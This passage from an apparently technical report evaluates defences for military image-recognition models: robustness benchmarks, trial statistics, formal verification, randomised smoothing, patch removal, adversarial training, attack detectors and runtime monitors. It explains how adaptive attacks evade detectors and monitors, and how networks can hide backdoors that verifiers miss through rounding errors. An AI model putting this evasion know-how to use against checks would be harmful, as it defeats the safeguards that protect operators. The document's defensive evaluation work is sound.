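The last two columns show how much a fixed set of attacks can miss. MeanSparse would rank first on AutoAttack alone, but it adds an operation that hides part of the gradient, and an attack that works around the operation lowers its score by 2.2 points. For Stable Neural ODE, testers computed the attack on the simpler model inside the defence and transferred it to the full defence. *k*-Winners-Take-All lost more than half its remaining accuracy, partly because testers restarted Square Attack 30 times. The network from Mądry and colleagues has held up well, with a current figure within two points of the result of their own twenty-step attack.

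Models have improved considerably since then, but the best one still gets one picture in four wrong under changes that people hardly notice. The task is easy, with only ten classes. On CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes, the leading model in RobustBench gets 75.2 per cent of clean pictures right and 42.7 per cent under attack. Neither list includes results for radar, infrared or overhead pictures of military vehicles, so the rankings help a Pentagon developer choose a training method but do not predict how well a tank detector will do.

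### One budget and one rule are not enough

A ranking at a single budget can also be misleading. Scionis and colleagues tested 30 defended models with combinations of attacks that search for the smallest successful change. At the usual L2 budget on CIFAR-10, one model got 70.3 per cent right and another 58.9. At larger budgets the order reversed, and the second model scored slightly higher over the whole curve of accuracy against budget. The researchers also ranked the 20 CIFAR-10 models with AutoAttack at different L2 budgets, and 17 of them moved at least five places.

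Changing how testers measure the size of an alteration has an even larger effect. The model that did best when testers capped the change to each pixel kept 66.7 per cent accuracy under that limit, but 7.8 per cent when they instead capped the sum of all the pixel changes. Its developers had trained it against only the first kind of attack. An enemy who paints a patch does not have to keep within either limit, so a high score under one of them is weak evidence that a model would resist the patch.

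Talluri reports on a benchmark that tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each. Average robustness had improved, but the models did worse than guessing when the attacker could choose the most damaging kind of attack. An average over attacks would be the right measure only if the enemy picked one at random.

These combined attacks sometimes find errors that AutoAttack misses. On one model for everyday photographs, AutoAttack gave an L2 robust accuracy of 20.3 per cent and the new combination gave 15.5 per cent. When the change to each pixel was capped instead, AutoAttack was slightly stronger on average. Scionis and colleagues included only attacks that use gradients, so their method can overestimate the robustness of a defence that hides its gradients. Testers would do best to run both methods, then add an attack designed for the particular defence.

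### How many trials are enough?

CDAO notes that AI makes it harder to answer the old question of how much testing is enough. For random conditions, statistics gives a clear answer. Suppose a detector passes 300 independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. That chance is 5 per cent when *p* is about 1 per cent, and smaller for any higher rate. Testers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. A quick approximation is to divide 3 by the number of trials:

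| Independent trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Even if Amelia's detector had handled all five pictures correctly, it could still fail nearly half the time. With 300 trials, the upper limit on the failure rate is 1 per cent if there are no failures, and a single failure raises it to about 1.6 per cent.

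The trials have to be independent, but video frames usually aren't. Suppose the 300 pictures are 30 frames from each of ten flights, and the detector either works throughout a flight or fails throughout it. The testers then have only ten independent trials, and the failure rate could be as high as 26 per cent. They also have to draw the trials from mission conditions.

Attack tests have a sampling error too. With 1,000 pictures, the robust accuracy of 61 per cent has a margin of about 3 points either way. That margin covers the choice of pictures but not the choice of attacks, and a better attack could lower the score by much more than 3 points. A careful report would therefore give the score with its margin, the budget and how it is measured, the attacks tried, and what the attacker knew.

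The limit of 1 per cent no longer holds once an enemy chooses the inputs. The detector might fail only when a vehicle carries a certain arrangement of branches, which occurs by chance in 0.5 per cent of pictures. In that case, 300 random trials have a 22 per cent chance of including no such picture, and the detector would pass. An enemy who discovers the arrangement can put it on every vehicle, raising the failure rate from 0.5 per cent to 100 per cent. More random trials would make testers more likely to find the arrangement, but finding a rarer one might take millions. Searching with an attack is much faster, although a failed search does not prove that no such arrangement exists.

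## Can robustness be proved instead of tested?

Even if every attack tried on a model fails, a better one might succeed. A certificate is a mathematical proof that, for one input, no change within a stated limit alters the model's output. Verification tools can now prove or disprove this in seconds for small control networks, and they can handle some large image classifiers. But most certificates for images cover changes far smaller than a painted patch.

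### What a certificate guarantees

In the previous section's example, a model still got 610 of 1,000 test pictures right under every attack tried. Suppose a verification tool then proves that for 450 of those 610, no change within the same budget alters the label. The model's certified accuracy is 45 per cent. The other 160 pictures are undecided, because nobody has found either an attack or a proof. The true robust accuracy therefore lies between 45 and 61 per cent, a range that better attacks can narrow from above and better proof methods from below.

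Each certificate applies to one picture, one budget and one way of measuring the change. The next video frame needs its own.

### Passing ranges through a network

One way to get a certificate is to give the network a range for each pixel instead of a single number, then calculate the range of scores that could come out. This is interval bound propagation. Here is a made-up network with two pixels, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and two neurons, *a* and *b*. A positive score means "tank":

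*a* = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂)

*b* = max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂)

score = *b* − *a* − 0.45

Each neuron outputs zero when its sum is negative. Engineers call a neuron of this kind a ReLU, and many vision networks consist largely of them. The table follows the ranges through the network for two budgets:

| Quantity | Unaltered picture | Each pixel may change by 0.05 | Each pixel may change by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
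| *x*₁ | 0.6 | 0.55 to 0.65 | 0.5 to 0.7 |
| *x*₂ | 0.4 | 0.35 to 0.45 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| *a* | 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0 to 0.4 |
| *b* | 1.0 | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| Score | 0.35 | 0.15 to 0.55 | −0.05 to 0.75 |

To find the lowest possible result of a subtraction, the tool subtracts the highest possible second number from the lowest possible first number. With the smaller budget, the score cannot fall below 0.15, so a single pass proves that the label stays "tank" for every altered picture within that budget.

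With the larger budget, the range includes negative scores, so the proof fails even though the network is safe. The computed minimum of −0.05 combines the lowest *b*, which requires *x*₁ to be 0.5, with the highest *a*, which requires *x*₁ to be 0.7. No picture can have both values of *x*₁, and the real minimum is 0.15.

The tool can fix this by cutting the range of *x*₁ at 0.6 and analysing each half separately. The lowest score is then 0.05 in both halves, which proves that the label holds. The tool can also carry formulas through the network instead of plain ranges. Both neurons stay switched on here, so *x*₁ cancels out, *b* − *a* equals 2*x*₂, and the tool finds the exact minimum. When a neuron might be on or off, the tool encloses its output between two straight lines, which loses some precision.

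Splitting can take a lot of computation because each neuron that might be on or off doubles the number of cases. With 300 such neurons, there could be about 10⁹⁰ cases. In practice, tools usually don't need to split on most neurons.

### Collision avoidance for unmanned aircraft

The best-known safety-critical example is ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft to stay on course or to turn weakly or strongly left or right. The original design looks up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is too big for older aircraft computers. Engineers therefore trained 45 small networks as a possible replacement that takes up less than 3 megabytes in total. Each network has 300 ReLUs, about 13,000 parameters and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds.

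Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but these cannot rule out bad advice between the tested points. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) instead checked ten properties, each over a whole region of inputs. They proved that 42 networks never output "clear of conflict" in defined situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead. For another property, they found an input on which a network disagreed with the table, and they planned to correct this by retraining. The work was slow, with one property taking about 110 hours of computing for 41 networks and the tool running out of time on the other four.

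Tools are now much faster. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that three tools settled all 186 questions about these networks, with a limit of 116 seconds per question. The tools proved 139 properties and found counterexamples to the other 47.

However, none of the ten properties rules out a collision. ACAS Xu switches between its networks according to its previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, and every turn changes the inputs to the next decision. Proving that the aircraft will not collide means analysing this whole loop, including how they move. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) analysed the loop by working backwards from unsafe states and found the early network version unsafe. But *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural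 Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) verified the whole loop for two simplified systems inspired by early versions of ACAS Xu and its counterpart for crewed aircraft.

### What the tools can handle now

The main track of the 2026 competition had 3,373 questions, and the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 94 per cent of them. It combines the formula method with splitting and runs on graphics chips. These are some of its results:

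| Networks | Parameters | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG16, for everyday photographs | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Two classifiers for CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Two small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Three traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

A network's number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG16 is by far the largest network here, but some questions about it allowed changes to only one pixel. The transformers are tiny but combine numbers in more complicated ways, and many questions about them remained unresolved even though each pixel could change by only 1 step in 255. On the traffic signs, where each pixel could change by 1 to 15 steps, the tool found many successful attacks but did not prove robustness in any case.

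The competition also included an object detector, which is closer to military use. In 66 of 72 cases, α,β-CROWN proved that at least one box would still mark the same object. But the pictures were only 52 pixels square, and the designers had replaced most of the original detector with a much smaller network.

Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them much less accurate. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8 steps, one such network classified 57.2 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly and had a certified accuracy of 35.5 per cent. The top model in the RobustBench ranking is far more accurate on both unaltered and attacked pictures, but has no proof of robustness.

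Slow verification can also understate a network's robustness. With a budget of 2 steps, one network had a certified accuracy of 66.0 per cent. A wider version did better on unaltered pictures, but its certified accuracy was only 60.3 per cent because the tool reached its limit of 1,000 seconds per picture on another 14.3 per cent of the pictures.

### A majority vote over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing works with networks of almost any design or size because it does not analyse their layers. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes a version in which the software makes many copies of a picture and adds random noise to every pixel value. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The network classifies each copy, and the label with the most votes becomes the answer.

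If the network gives the winning label to a share *p* of all possible noisy copies, and *p* is more than half, then no change smaller than *R* can alter the result of the vote:

*R* = σΦ⁻¹(*p*)

Here *R* is an L2 size, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with brightness measured from 0 to 1. Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Since 99 per cent of the curve lies below 2.33, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33. With σ = 0.25 and *p* = 0.99, *R* is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58. If *p* is 0.9, *R* falls to 0.32.

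The formula comes from working out how far an attacker can shift the vote. Adding a perturbation δ to the picture moves the cloud of noisy copies by δ. The worst case for the defender is a flat decision boundary at right angles to δ, because the cloud then moves straight towards it. In that case, the winning share falls from *p* to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − ‖δ‖/σ), where ‖δ‖ is the size of the perturbation. This share stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(*p*).

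The theorem is certain, but nobody can calculate *p* exactly for a large network. Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each picture and used a cautious lower limit, which left at most a 0.1 per cent chance that a certificate was wrong. For that limit to reach 0.99, about 99,100 of the copies have to get the same label. Even if all 100,000 agree, the limit stays slightly below 1, so with σ = 0.25 the radius cannot exceed about 0.95.

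Certifying one everyday photograph took 110 seconds. A drone camera recording 30 frames a second would take 3,300 more pictures in that time. Processing the noisy copies of the image in parallel helps, but *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) still gives the usual number of copies as tens or hundreds of thousands.

A vote without a certificate is much faster. With 100 copies it took 0.15 seconds, but the software gave no answer for 12 per cent of the pictures because the vote was too close. An attacker can exploit this by pushing the vote towards a tie. A tank crew trying to avoid detection may benefit as much from a detector that gives no answer as from one that misses the tank.

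### How large is the guaranteed radius?

A radius of 0.58 is tiny for a whole picture. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 brightness values. If an attacker spreads the change evenly over all of them, each can move by 0.0015 of the brightness range, or 0.38 of a grey level on the usual 0–255 scale. Researchers commonly use a limit of 8 grey levels per value. Changing every value by that much gives an L2 size of about 12, roughly twenty times the radius.

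A patch is even further outside the radius. One that covers 50 by 50 pixels and changes every value by half the brightness range has a size of √(7,500 × 0.5²), or about 43, which is about 75 times the radius. More noise would increase the radius, but reaching 43 with 100,000 copies would require a σ of about 11 times the brightness range, which would destroy the picture.

Noise also lowers accuracy well before that point. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, Cohen and colleagues certified 49 per cent of test pictures at a radius of 0.5 but only 12 per cent at a radius of 3. The model for the larger radius used four times as much noise, and its ordinary accuracy was 44 per cent, compared with 67 per cent for the other model.

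Developers can also get certificates without noisy copies by limiting how fast the network's scores can change. If the winning label leads by *m*, and an input change of size *d* can reduce that lead by at most *K* × *d*, then no input change smaller than *m*/*K* can alter the label. Multiplying the layers' limits gives a simple limit for the whole network, but it can be much higher than the true one. For example, if each of twenty layers at most doubles a change, the calculated limit is about a million.

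*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids this growth by using layers that cannot enlarge a change. Its networks have one to two billion parameters, while most earlier networks of this type had at most 32 million. At a radius of 1 on ImageNet, they raised certified accuracy by up to 8 percentage points over earlier networks of this type, with no sampling error. Model size is therefore less of an obstacle than it was, but a radius of 1 is still small compared with the change a patch makes.

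### Can the proof itself be wrong?

Proofs usually assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, so the order of the steps can change the answer. In standard double-precision arithmetic, 10¹⁶ + 1 − 10¹⁶ gives 0 if the computer works from left to right, and 1 if it does the subtraction first. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) showed that rounding can invalidate a verifier's guarantee.

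An attacker who supplies the network could exploit this to hide a backdoor. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect the order and precision of the arithmetic on the machine running them. Such a network can behave well under the verifier's assumptions and badly once deployed, and every verifier they tested was vulnerable. A developer is unlikely to create such a network by accident. Networks that use only whole numbers avoid the rounding problem.

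Verification tools also have bugs. In the 2026 competition, eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner made one such error and the fourth-placed tool made 94. A false proof is harder to catch than a false counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer questions, although the winner managed only 123. The designers had removed most pictures with known attacks, so the competition had little chance of exposing a false proof on these questions. Ladner and colleagues want future tools to supply proofs that other software can check.

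### Does the proof cover what the mission needs?

The Department of Defense encourages its testers to use formal methods, a family of mathematical techniques that includes these proofs, alongside physical tests. It argues that formal methods can cover rare cases that tests never reach and, where they apply, give more confidence than testing. For example, engineers can list the outputs that would put a system in a hazardous state and prove that those outputs cannot occur. The department also warns in its guidebook that formal methods require staff with special expertise and a precise statement of the property to be proved. The guidebook's example of scale, a network of 10,000 neurons verified in 2018, is now out of date.

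The main objection is that engineers can seldom prove the property a mission requires. They can prove only that a detector's label stays the same under small changes to particular images. They cannot prove that it finds every tank, because nobody can define "tank" as a formula over pixels.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), who include a researcher from Australia's defence science agency, raise this objection in *Position*. They point out that a certificate does not show that the label is right or that the picture is free of tampering. If paint has already made the detector call a tank a lorry, a certificate may guarantee the label "lorry". Certificates also usually do not cover changes such as rotation, and they can help attackers by revealing how large a change must be to succeed. Cullen and colleagues therefore want only trusted users to see certificates.

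This criticism applies most strongly in the field, where nobody knows the right label. In a test with labelled pictures, certified accuracy counts only correct answers, so it sets a minimum for accuracy on those pictures against any enemy who keeps changes within the budget. The larger problem for military vision systems is that an enemy using paint has no reason to limit changes to that budget.

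Defenders of formal methods can reply that proofs suit small controllers better than camera-based systems. A controller has a few inputs in physical units, such as distance and speed, so engineers can write the safety requirement directly and prove it for a whole region of inputs. In one set of competition problems, tools had to determine whether control networks with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters met safety conditions across the entire permitted range of states. Three tools settled all twelve problems, proving the conditions in six and refuting them in six.

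Designers can apply the same approach to a small monitor that overrides a large network, and leave the large network to ordinary testing. They don't have to repeat the proof when they retrain the large network, as long as the monitor stays the same. But the proof assumes that the monitor's inputs are correct. If a patch makes the vision system report an obstacle at 500 metres when it is 50 metres away, a verified monitor will respond as it should to an obstacle at 500 metres.

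## How can attacks be detected and their damage limited?

Proofs of robustness rarely cover changes as large as a painted patch, so designers add other defences to catch some attacks and limit the harm from the rest. Software can clean a picture before the model receives it, training can make the model harder to fool, a detector can flag suspicious inputs, and a monitor can hand control to a simpler system. In laboratory tests, most of these defences help against an attacker who does not know about them, but they usually help much less against one who does.

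### Cleaning the picture

The cleaning methods that need the least computation are ordinary image operations, such as JPEG compression or adding a little noise, which disrupt a faint perturbation. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested both on AI agents that read images of web-shop pages. Compression lowered accuracy on clean pages by 3.0 percentage points. On attacked pages, accuracy with compression was 40.0 per cent when the attacker did not know about it, but 8.3 per cent when the attacker designed the perturbation to survive it. With added noise, the corresponding figures were 39.6 and 12.1 per cent. The test used only 60 pages, but the gaps are too wide to be due to chance.

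A more elaborate method uses a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to turn noise into pictures. The software adds enough noise to mask the perturbation, and the generator then removes the noise in steps. The best-known version, DiffPure, was originally reported to have a robust accuracy of 71.29 per cent on CIFAR-10. *ADBM* (2024) computed the gradient through the whole cleaning process, averaged it over many random runs, and reduced the figure to 45.83 per cent. Habibi and colleagues still use 71.29 per cent as the benchmark for their own randomised network, which makes the gap between their 76.6 per cent and the result of an established defence look smaller than it is.

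Cleaning seldom recovers the original picture. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that it mostly smooths a perturbation or redirects its effect, so an attacker can exploit what remains. The generator also makes every picture more like its own training data. According to *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (2025), this lowers accuracy on unattacked pictures that differ slightly from that data, especially in colour. A drone that flies from desert to snow could therefore lose accuracy both from the change in scenery and from the cleaning.

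### Removing patches

A patch is too strong to filter out, so most tools try to find it and cover it. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven such defences on pictures of pedestrians with 94 types of patch. With no defence, the detectors' average precision was 31 per cent. NutNet, which looks for blocks of the picture unlike its training data, raised it to 77 per cent and took about 0.07 seconds per picture. PAD reached 76 per cent but took about 30 seconds, during which a drone camera would record 900 more frames.

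PAD did worse with printed patches because it often misidentified people as patches and removed them. A military version could make the same error with a tank under a camouflage net, so tests would have to include camouflaged vehicles without patches.

Patches that look like ordinary pictures, such as one of a dog, are harder to remove. The best tool improved average precision by only 13 points against them, compared with up to 43 points against more artificial patterns. But the ordinary-looking patches also did less damage. Without a defence, average precision was 71 to 73 per cent with these patches and 34 to 44 per cent with the artificial ones.

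*DisPatch* (Ma, Aldeen and colleagues, 2025) replaces suspicious areas of a picture instead of covering them. It divides the picture into a checkerboard of 32 by 32 squares. A diffusion model redraws the white squares using the black ones as context, then the black squares using the white ones. Patches change more than ordinary scenery, so the software sorts the pixels into two groups by how much they changed and replaces only the group that changed more.

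Across three detectors and three kinds of patch, this defence raised average precision from 69 to 89 per cent. The researchers also wore a printed patch 12 inches square, which hid the wearer from one detector in 80 to 100 per cent of frames without the defence and in 17 to 26 per cent with it. The defence takes 0.32 seconds per picture, during which a drone flying at 20 metres a second covers 6.4 metres. Ma and colleagues recommend the method mainly for reviewing recorded video.

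They report that the defence also withstands attackers who know about it, but the evidence is weak. Their attack tried to fool the detector on the uncleaned picture while keeping the patch similar after redrawing. These goals conflicted so strongly that the resulting patches hardly worked even with no defence. A harder test would search directly for patches that fool the detector after the redrawing, as *ADBM* did with DiffPure.

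Zheng and colleagues found that adapted attacks could substantially bypass existing tools. One tool looks for abrupt changes between pixels, so an attacker can evade it by making the patch smoother. PAD held up better, but partly because its complicated software makes gradients hard to compute. There is better reason to trust two tools that look for properties a patch needs to work, such as unusually strong activity inside the detector. An attacker who suppresses that activity also weakens the patch.

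### Training on attacks

Adversarial training changes the model instead of the picture. It solves a problem with two parts:

minimise over θ the average over (*x*, *y*) of [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, *x* + δ, *y*) ]

The part in brackets is the evasion attack described earlier, and the outer part is ordinary training on the attacked pictures. The program attacks a batch of pictures, updates the parameters once, and attacks the next batch using the new parameters. With ten attack steps per batch, each update takes about eleven passes through the network instead of one. The largest CIFAR-10 training run that Habibi and colleagues cite took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations, even though the pictures are only 32 pixels wide.

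Wickramasinghe and colleagues applied adversarial training to SAR target recognition in *ARMOR*. They trained three networks on the ten MSTAR vehicles with ten-step attacks, then tested them with twenty-step attacks. In both cases each pixel could change by up to 8 steps in 255. Because robust networks tend to be large, they also removed the parts that contributed least to robustness, stored most of the parameters at lower precision, and ran the result on an FPGA, a chip with circuits that engineers can configure for one task:

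| Network and hardware | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Size | Time per image | Energy per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attn-CNN, full, graphics chip | 97.6% | 75.7% | 1.96 MB | 2.82 ms | 197 mJ |
| Attn-CNN, compressed, FPGA | 97.5% | 73.8% | 0.54 MB | 0.44 ms | 12 mJ |
| AlexNet, full, graphics chip | 92.3% | 75.4% | 228 MB | 1.08 ms | 170 mJ |
| AlexNet, compressed, FPGA | 92.4% | 73.1% | 12.5 MB | 0.22 ms | 6 mJ |
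| Two-Stream, full, graphics chip | 94.8% | 83.8% | 1.01 MB | 0.95 ms | 68 mJ |
| Two-Stream, compressed, FPGA | 94.1% | 82.5% | 0.18 MB | 0.29 ms | 7 mJ |

Compression reduced accuracy under attack by at most 2.3 percentage points, so limited hardware does not necessarily prevent a small satellite or drone from carrying such a model. On a smaller chip, similar to those built for spacecraft, the fastest version of Attn-CNN cut the time per image from 17.4 to 3.3 milliseconds, but accuracy under attack fell from 75.7 to 70.8 per cent.

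The robustness figures are less reliable than the hardware ones. The test used the same attack as the training, with twice as many steps, so a different attack might do more damage. On a harder set of five ship types with only 500 training images, no network exceeded 55 per cent accuracy on clean images or 43 per cent under attack.

A defence against adversarial patches needs to be trained on examples of them. Woo and Lee recommend placing patches realistically both on and beside the vehicle, because those on it alter the object and those beside it alter the surroundings. Such training is difficult when labelled pictures are scarce, and one earlier attempt at adversarial training for detectors cut average precision on clean pictures by 36 per cent.

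Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) propose a different method, also called *ARMOR*, for overhead vehicle detectors with fewer than 1,000 training pictures. They black out everything outside the hand-drawn boxes and put a patch of random pixels on each vehicle, which takes less computation because they don't have to compute an attack. A final round of training mixes in the original pictures, because otherwise the detector might learn that anything not black is a car.

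With this training, the detector's confidence in cars carrying adversarial patches was up to 0.32 higher than with the best earlier defences, and its confidence on clean pictures stayed above 0.90. Blacking out the ground should also discourage the background shortcuts that Shaya found in radar models. However, confidence is only a rough guide to how many vehicles a detector misses. The training also places patches only on vehicles, not on the ground beside them.

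Adversarial training can also protect software that reads network traffic. Alatawi (2026), in *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, combined several adversarially trained intrusion detectors and cut the average attack success rate from 41 to 3 per cent. However, the attacks were generated using a substitute model, so an intruder who had stolen the detectors could probably succeed more often.

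### Flagging suspicious inputs

An attack detector gives each input a suspicion score without changing the model. The score may be based on low model confidence, unusual activity inside the network, or a large distance from the training data. The system then rejects inputs that score above a threshold or sends them to an analyst.

The trouble is that the attacker can include the detector in the calculation. If D is the suspicion score, the attacker solves

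maximise L(θ, *x* + δ, *y*) − λ · D(*x* + δ), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where λ sets how much weight to give to avoiding suspicion. A picture has so many pixels that both goals are often achievable. Take the earlier 10,000-pixel model, in which each pixel can move the tank score by 0.0003, and suppose the suspicion score is an equally simple sum with unrelated weights. For about 5,000 pixels, the change that lowers the tank score also lowers suspicion, and together these pixels lower both scores by 1.5. The attacker then uses 2,500 of the other pixels to lower the tank score by another 0.75, which raises suspicion by the same amount. The tank score has fallen from 2.2 to −0.05, so the model misses the tank, and suspicion is still 0.75 lower than for the unaltered picture. Real detectors are more complicated, but attackers can handle them in the same way.

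Published detectors and defences have repeatedly failed against later attacks. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detectors in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that defences could look strong only because they hid the gradient that attackers use. Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen more defences in 2020.

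There is also a theoretical reason to doubt detection, as Tramèr argued in 2022 that detecting adversarial examples is nearly as hard as classifying them correctly. A system that either gives the right label or rejects the input, for every change of size up to ε, could be turned into a classifier that never rejects and withstands changes up to ε/2. Given an altered picture, the classifier searches all pictures within ε/2 of it for one that the system accepts, and returns that label. The search always succeeds because the original picture, which the system accepts, is within range. Any picture it finds is within ε of the original, so the label is right. The search would take far too long to run, but a claim of near-perfect detection still implies robustness that nobody has yet achieved by other means.

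In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) directly attacked four older kinds of detector, set to wrongly flag about 5 per cent of clean pictures. Across three datasets, the detectors missed 97 to 100 per cent of the successful attacks. Vashagh and Razavi-Far's own design adds a second network, trained on attacks aimed at both networks. It rates a picture as highly suspicious when the second network gives little probability to the label that the first one chose.

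This design caught 39 per cent of attacks on CIFAR-10 at a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, and 21.5 per cent at a 1 per cent rate. It caught under 3 per cent when the attacker limited the total squared change instead of the change to each pixel. Without the training on adapted attacks, 99.8 per cent got through, so most of the benefit comes from a form of adversarial training.

*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a detector that compares each picture with 70 short descriptions and checks whether slight blurring or shifting changes the match. Against an ordinary gradient attack on CIFAR-10, it ranked an attacked picture as more suspicious than a clean one about 99 per cent of the time. When the attack also targeted the detector, the figure was 82 per cent. The detector took 29 milliseconds per picture, which is five times as long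 as simpler detectors and nearly all the time between frames at 30 frames a second.

### What is an alarm worth?

Even a detector that attackers have not adapted to can be hard to use, because attacks are rare. Suppose it catches 95 per cent of attacked frames and wrongly flags 1 per cent of clean ones, and one frame in 10,000 is attacked. A drone that records a million frames, a little over nine hours of video, will have 100 attacked frames and 999,900 clean ones:

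| | Frames | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked | 100 | 95 |
| Clean | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,094 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms (0.94 per cent) are real. An operator would get about 18 alarms a minute and soon learn to ignore them. For half the alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one clean frame in 10,500. At the rates that Vashagh and Razavi-Far measured against adapted attacks, about one alarm in 470 would be real.

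The same detector is far more useful where an attack is likely. If intelligence suggests that the enemy has started painting adversarial patterns on its vehicles, and one frame in 100 shows such a pattern, 49 per cent of alarms are real. Requiring alarms in three successive frames helps less than it might seem, because a strange-looking roof that sets off a false alarm in one frame will probably do so in the next two.

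Developers can make this problem worse by rewarding detection without accounting for false alarms. The Department of Defense gives the example of a chemical-agent detector whose contract pays only for catching attacks. Training then penalises missed attacks so heavily that false alarms may make the detector unusable on real missions.

### Comparing sensors

A second sensor can reveal an attack that software cannot find in the picture alone. Paint that hides a tank from a colour camera may not change its heat or radar reflection.

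The benefit of a second sensor depends on how designers combine the two models' outputs. Suppose a pattern makes the camera model miss 90 per cent of tanks, while the radar model independently misses 20 per cent. If the system reports a tank when either model detects one, it misses 0.9 × 0.2, or 18 per cent. If it requires both models to detect the tank, it misses 92 per cent. The first rule also passes on every false alarm from either model, so a sensible compromise is to report all detections but mark those made by only one model.

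Camera and radar can disagree even when there is no attack, because fog can block the camera but not the radar, and a small clock error can put the same tank in two places. They can also agree on a fake target, so comparing them might have confirmed the metal decoys in the Danish exercise as real. A second sensor also adds weight and uses more power, which may be too much for a small drone.

### Runtime assurance

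None of these defences stops every attack or handles every natural shift. Runtime assurance limits the damage by running the AI model alongside a simpler, more dependable alternative. A monitor checks in real time whether the model can be trusted, and a switch selects which output to use. For an aircraft's steering, the fallback might be a conventional autopilot that climbs and circles. A target detector often has no simple equivalent, so its fallback may be an analyst or a report that the result is inconclusive.

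The Department of Defense lists four questions that the monitor might consider. The first is whether the system is in a state that was rare or unknown during training, such as flying at 3,000 metres when all the training pictures were taken below 500. The monitor can check this with ordinary instruments, whose readings an attacker cannot change by painting a tank.

The monitor can also check whether an input falls outside the range of the training and test data. An image with snow in it might fail this check, but a faintly perturbed image probably would not, because it looks almost the same as the original. Another check is whether the output is unlike anything seen during training, such as a tank 30 metres long or 400 tanks in one field. This catches absurd errors but would miss a tank labelled as a lorry, because that output looks normal.

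The fourth question is whether a very small change to the input would alter the output. To test this, the monitor can add slight noise to several copies of the picture and see whether the label changes. This detects pictures close to a decision boundary, but an attacker who is able to alter the picture more can push it further past the boundary, where the wrong label is as stable under noise as a correct one.

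The value of the arrangement depends on all three parts. Take the earlier detector, which was right 95 per cent of the time in clear weather and 40 per cent in snow. Suppose the fallback is right 80 per cent of the time in any weather, and the monitor correctly switches to it in 90 per cent of snowy cases and needlessly in 5 per cent of clear ones:

| Share of snow | Model alone | Model with runtime assurance | Fallback alone |
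|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89.5% | 92.4% | 80% |
| 80% | 51.0% | 79.7% | 80% |

The gain is small in autumn and large in winter. By midwinter the fallback alone would do slightly better than the full system, because the monitor sometimes fails to detect the snow.

The extra parts add new ways for the system to fail. The monitor may accept a wrong answer or reject a right one. The switch may act too late, which matters most when the output steers a vehicle. The fallback may be inadequate in the conditions that trigger it. The parts may also interact badly. For example, a fallback might turn an aircraft away from a snowy valley. The monitor then classes the new view as familiar and restores the model, which turns the aircraft back towards the valley. Designers can reduce this risk by requiring several seconds of normal readings before the system switches back.

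If a person is the fallback, the Department of Defense tells testers to assess that person's attention, fatigue, response time and bias. It also asks for proof that the whole arrangement can run within the available power and cooling.

An enemy who cannot fool the model may still be able to exploit the monitor by scattering odd patterns that keep triggering the switch to the weaker fallback. The force must then rely on the fallback for as long as the patterns stay in view.

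Testers must trigger the fallback deliberately, because normal flights seldom use it. If the system switches to the fallback on one flight in 50, 300 flights include only about six uses. Even if all six succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 39 per cent.

### Watching for drift

A monitor that checks one input at a time will miss drift, which shows up only across many inputs. The simplest way to detect drift is to compare recent inputs with the training data, for example in brightness, vehicle size or how much the pictures differ from familiar ones. This comparison needs no labels and can run daily. It can detect that conditions have changed, but not whether accuracy has fallen.

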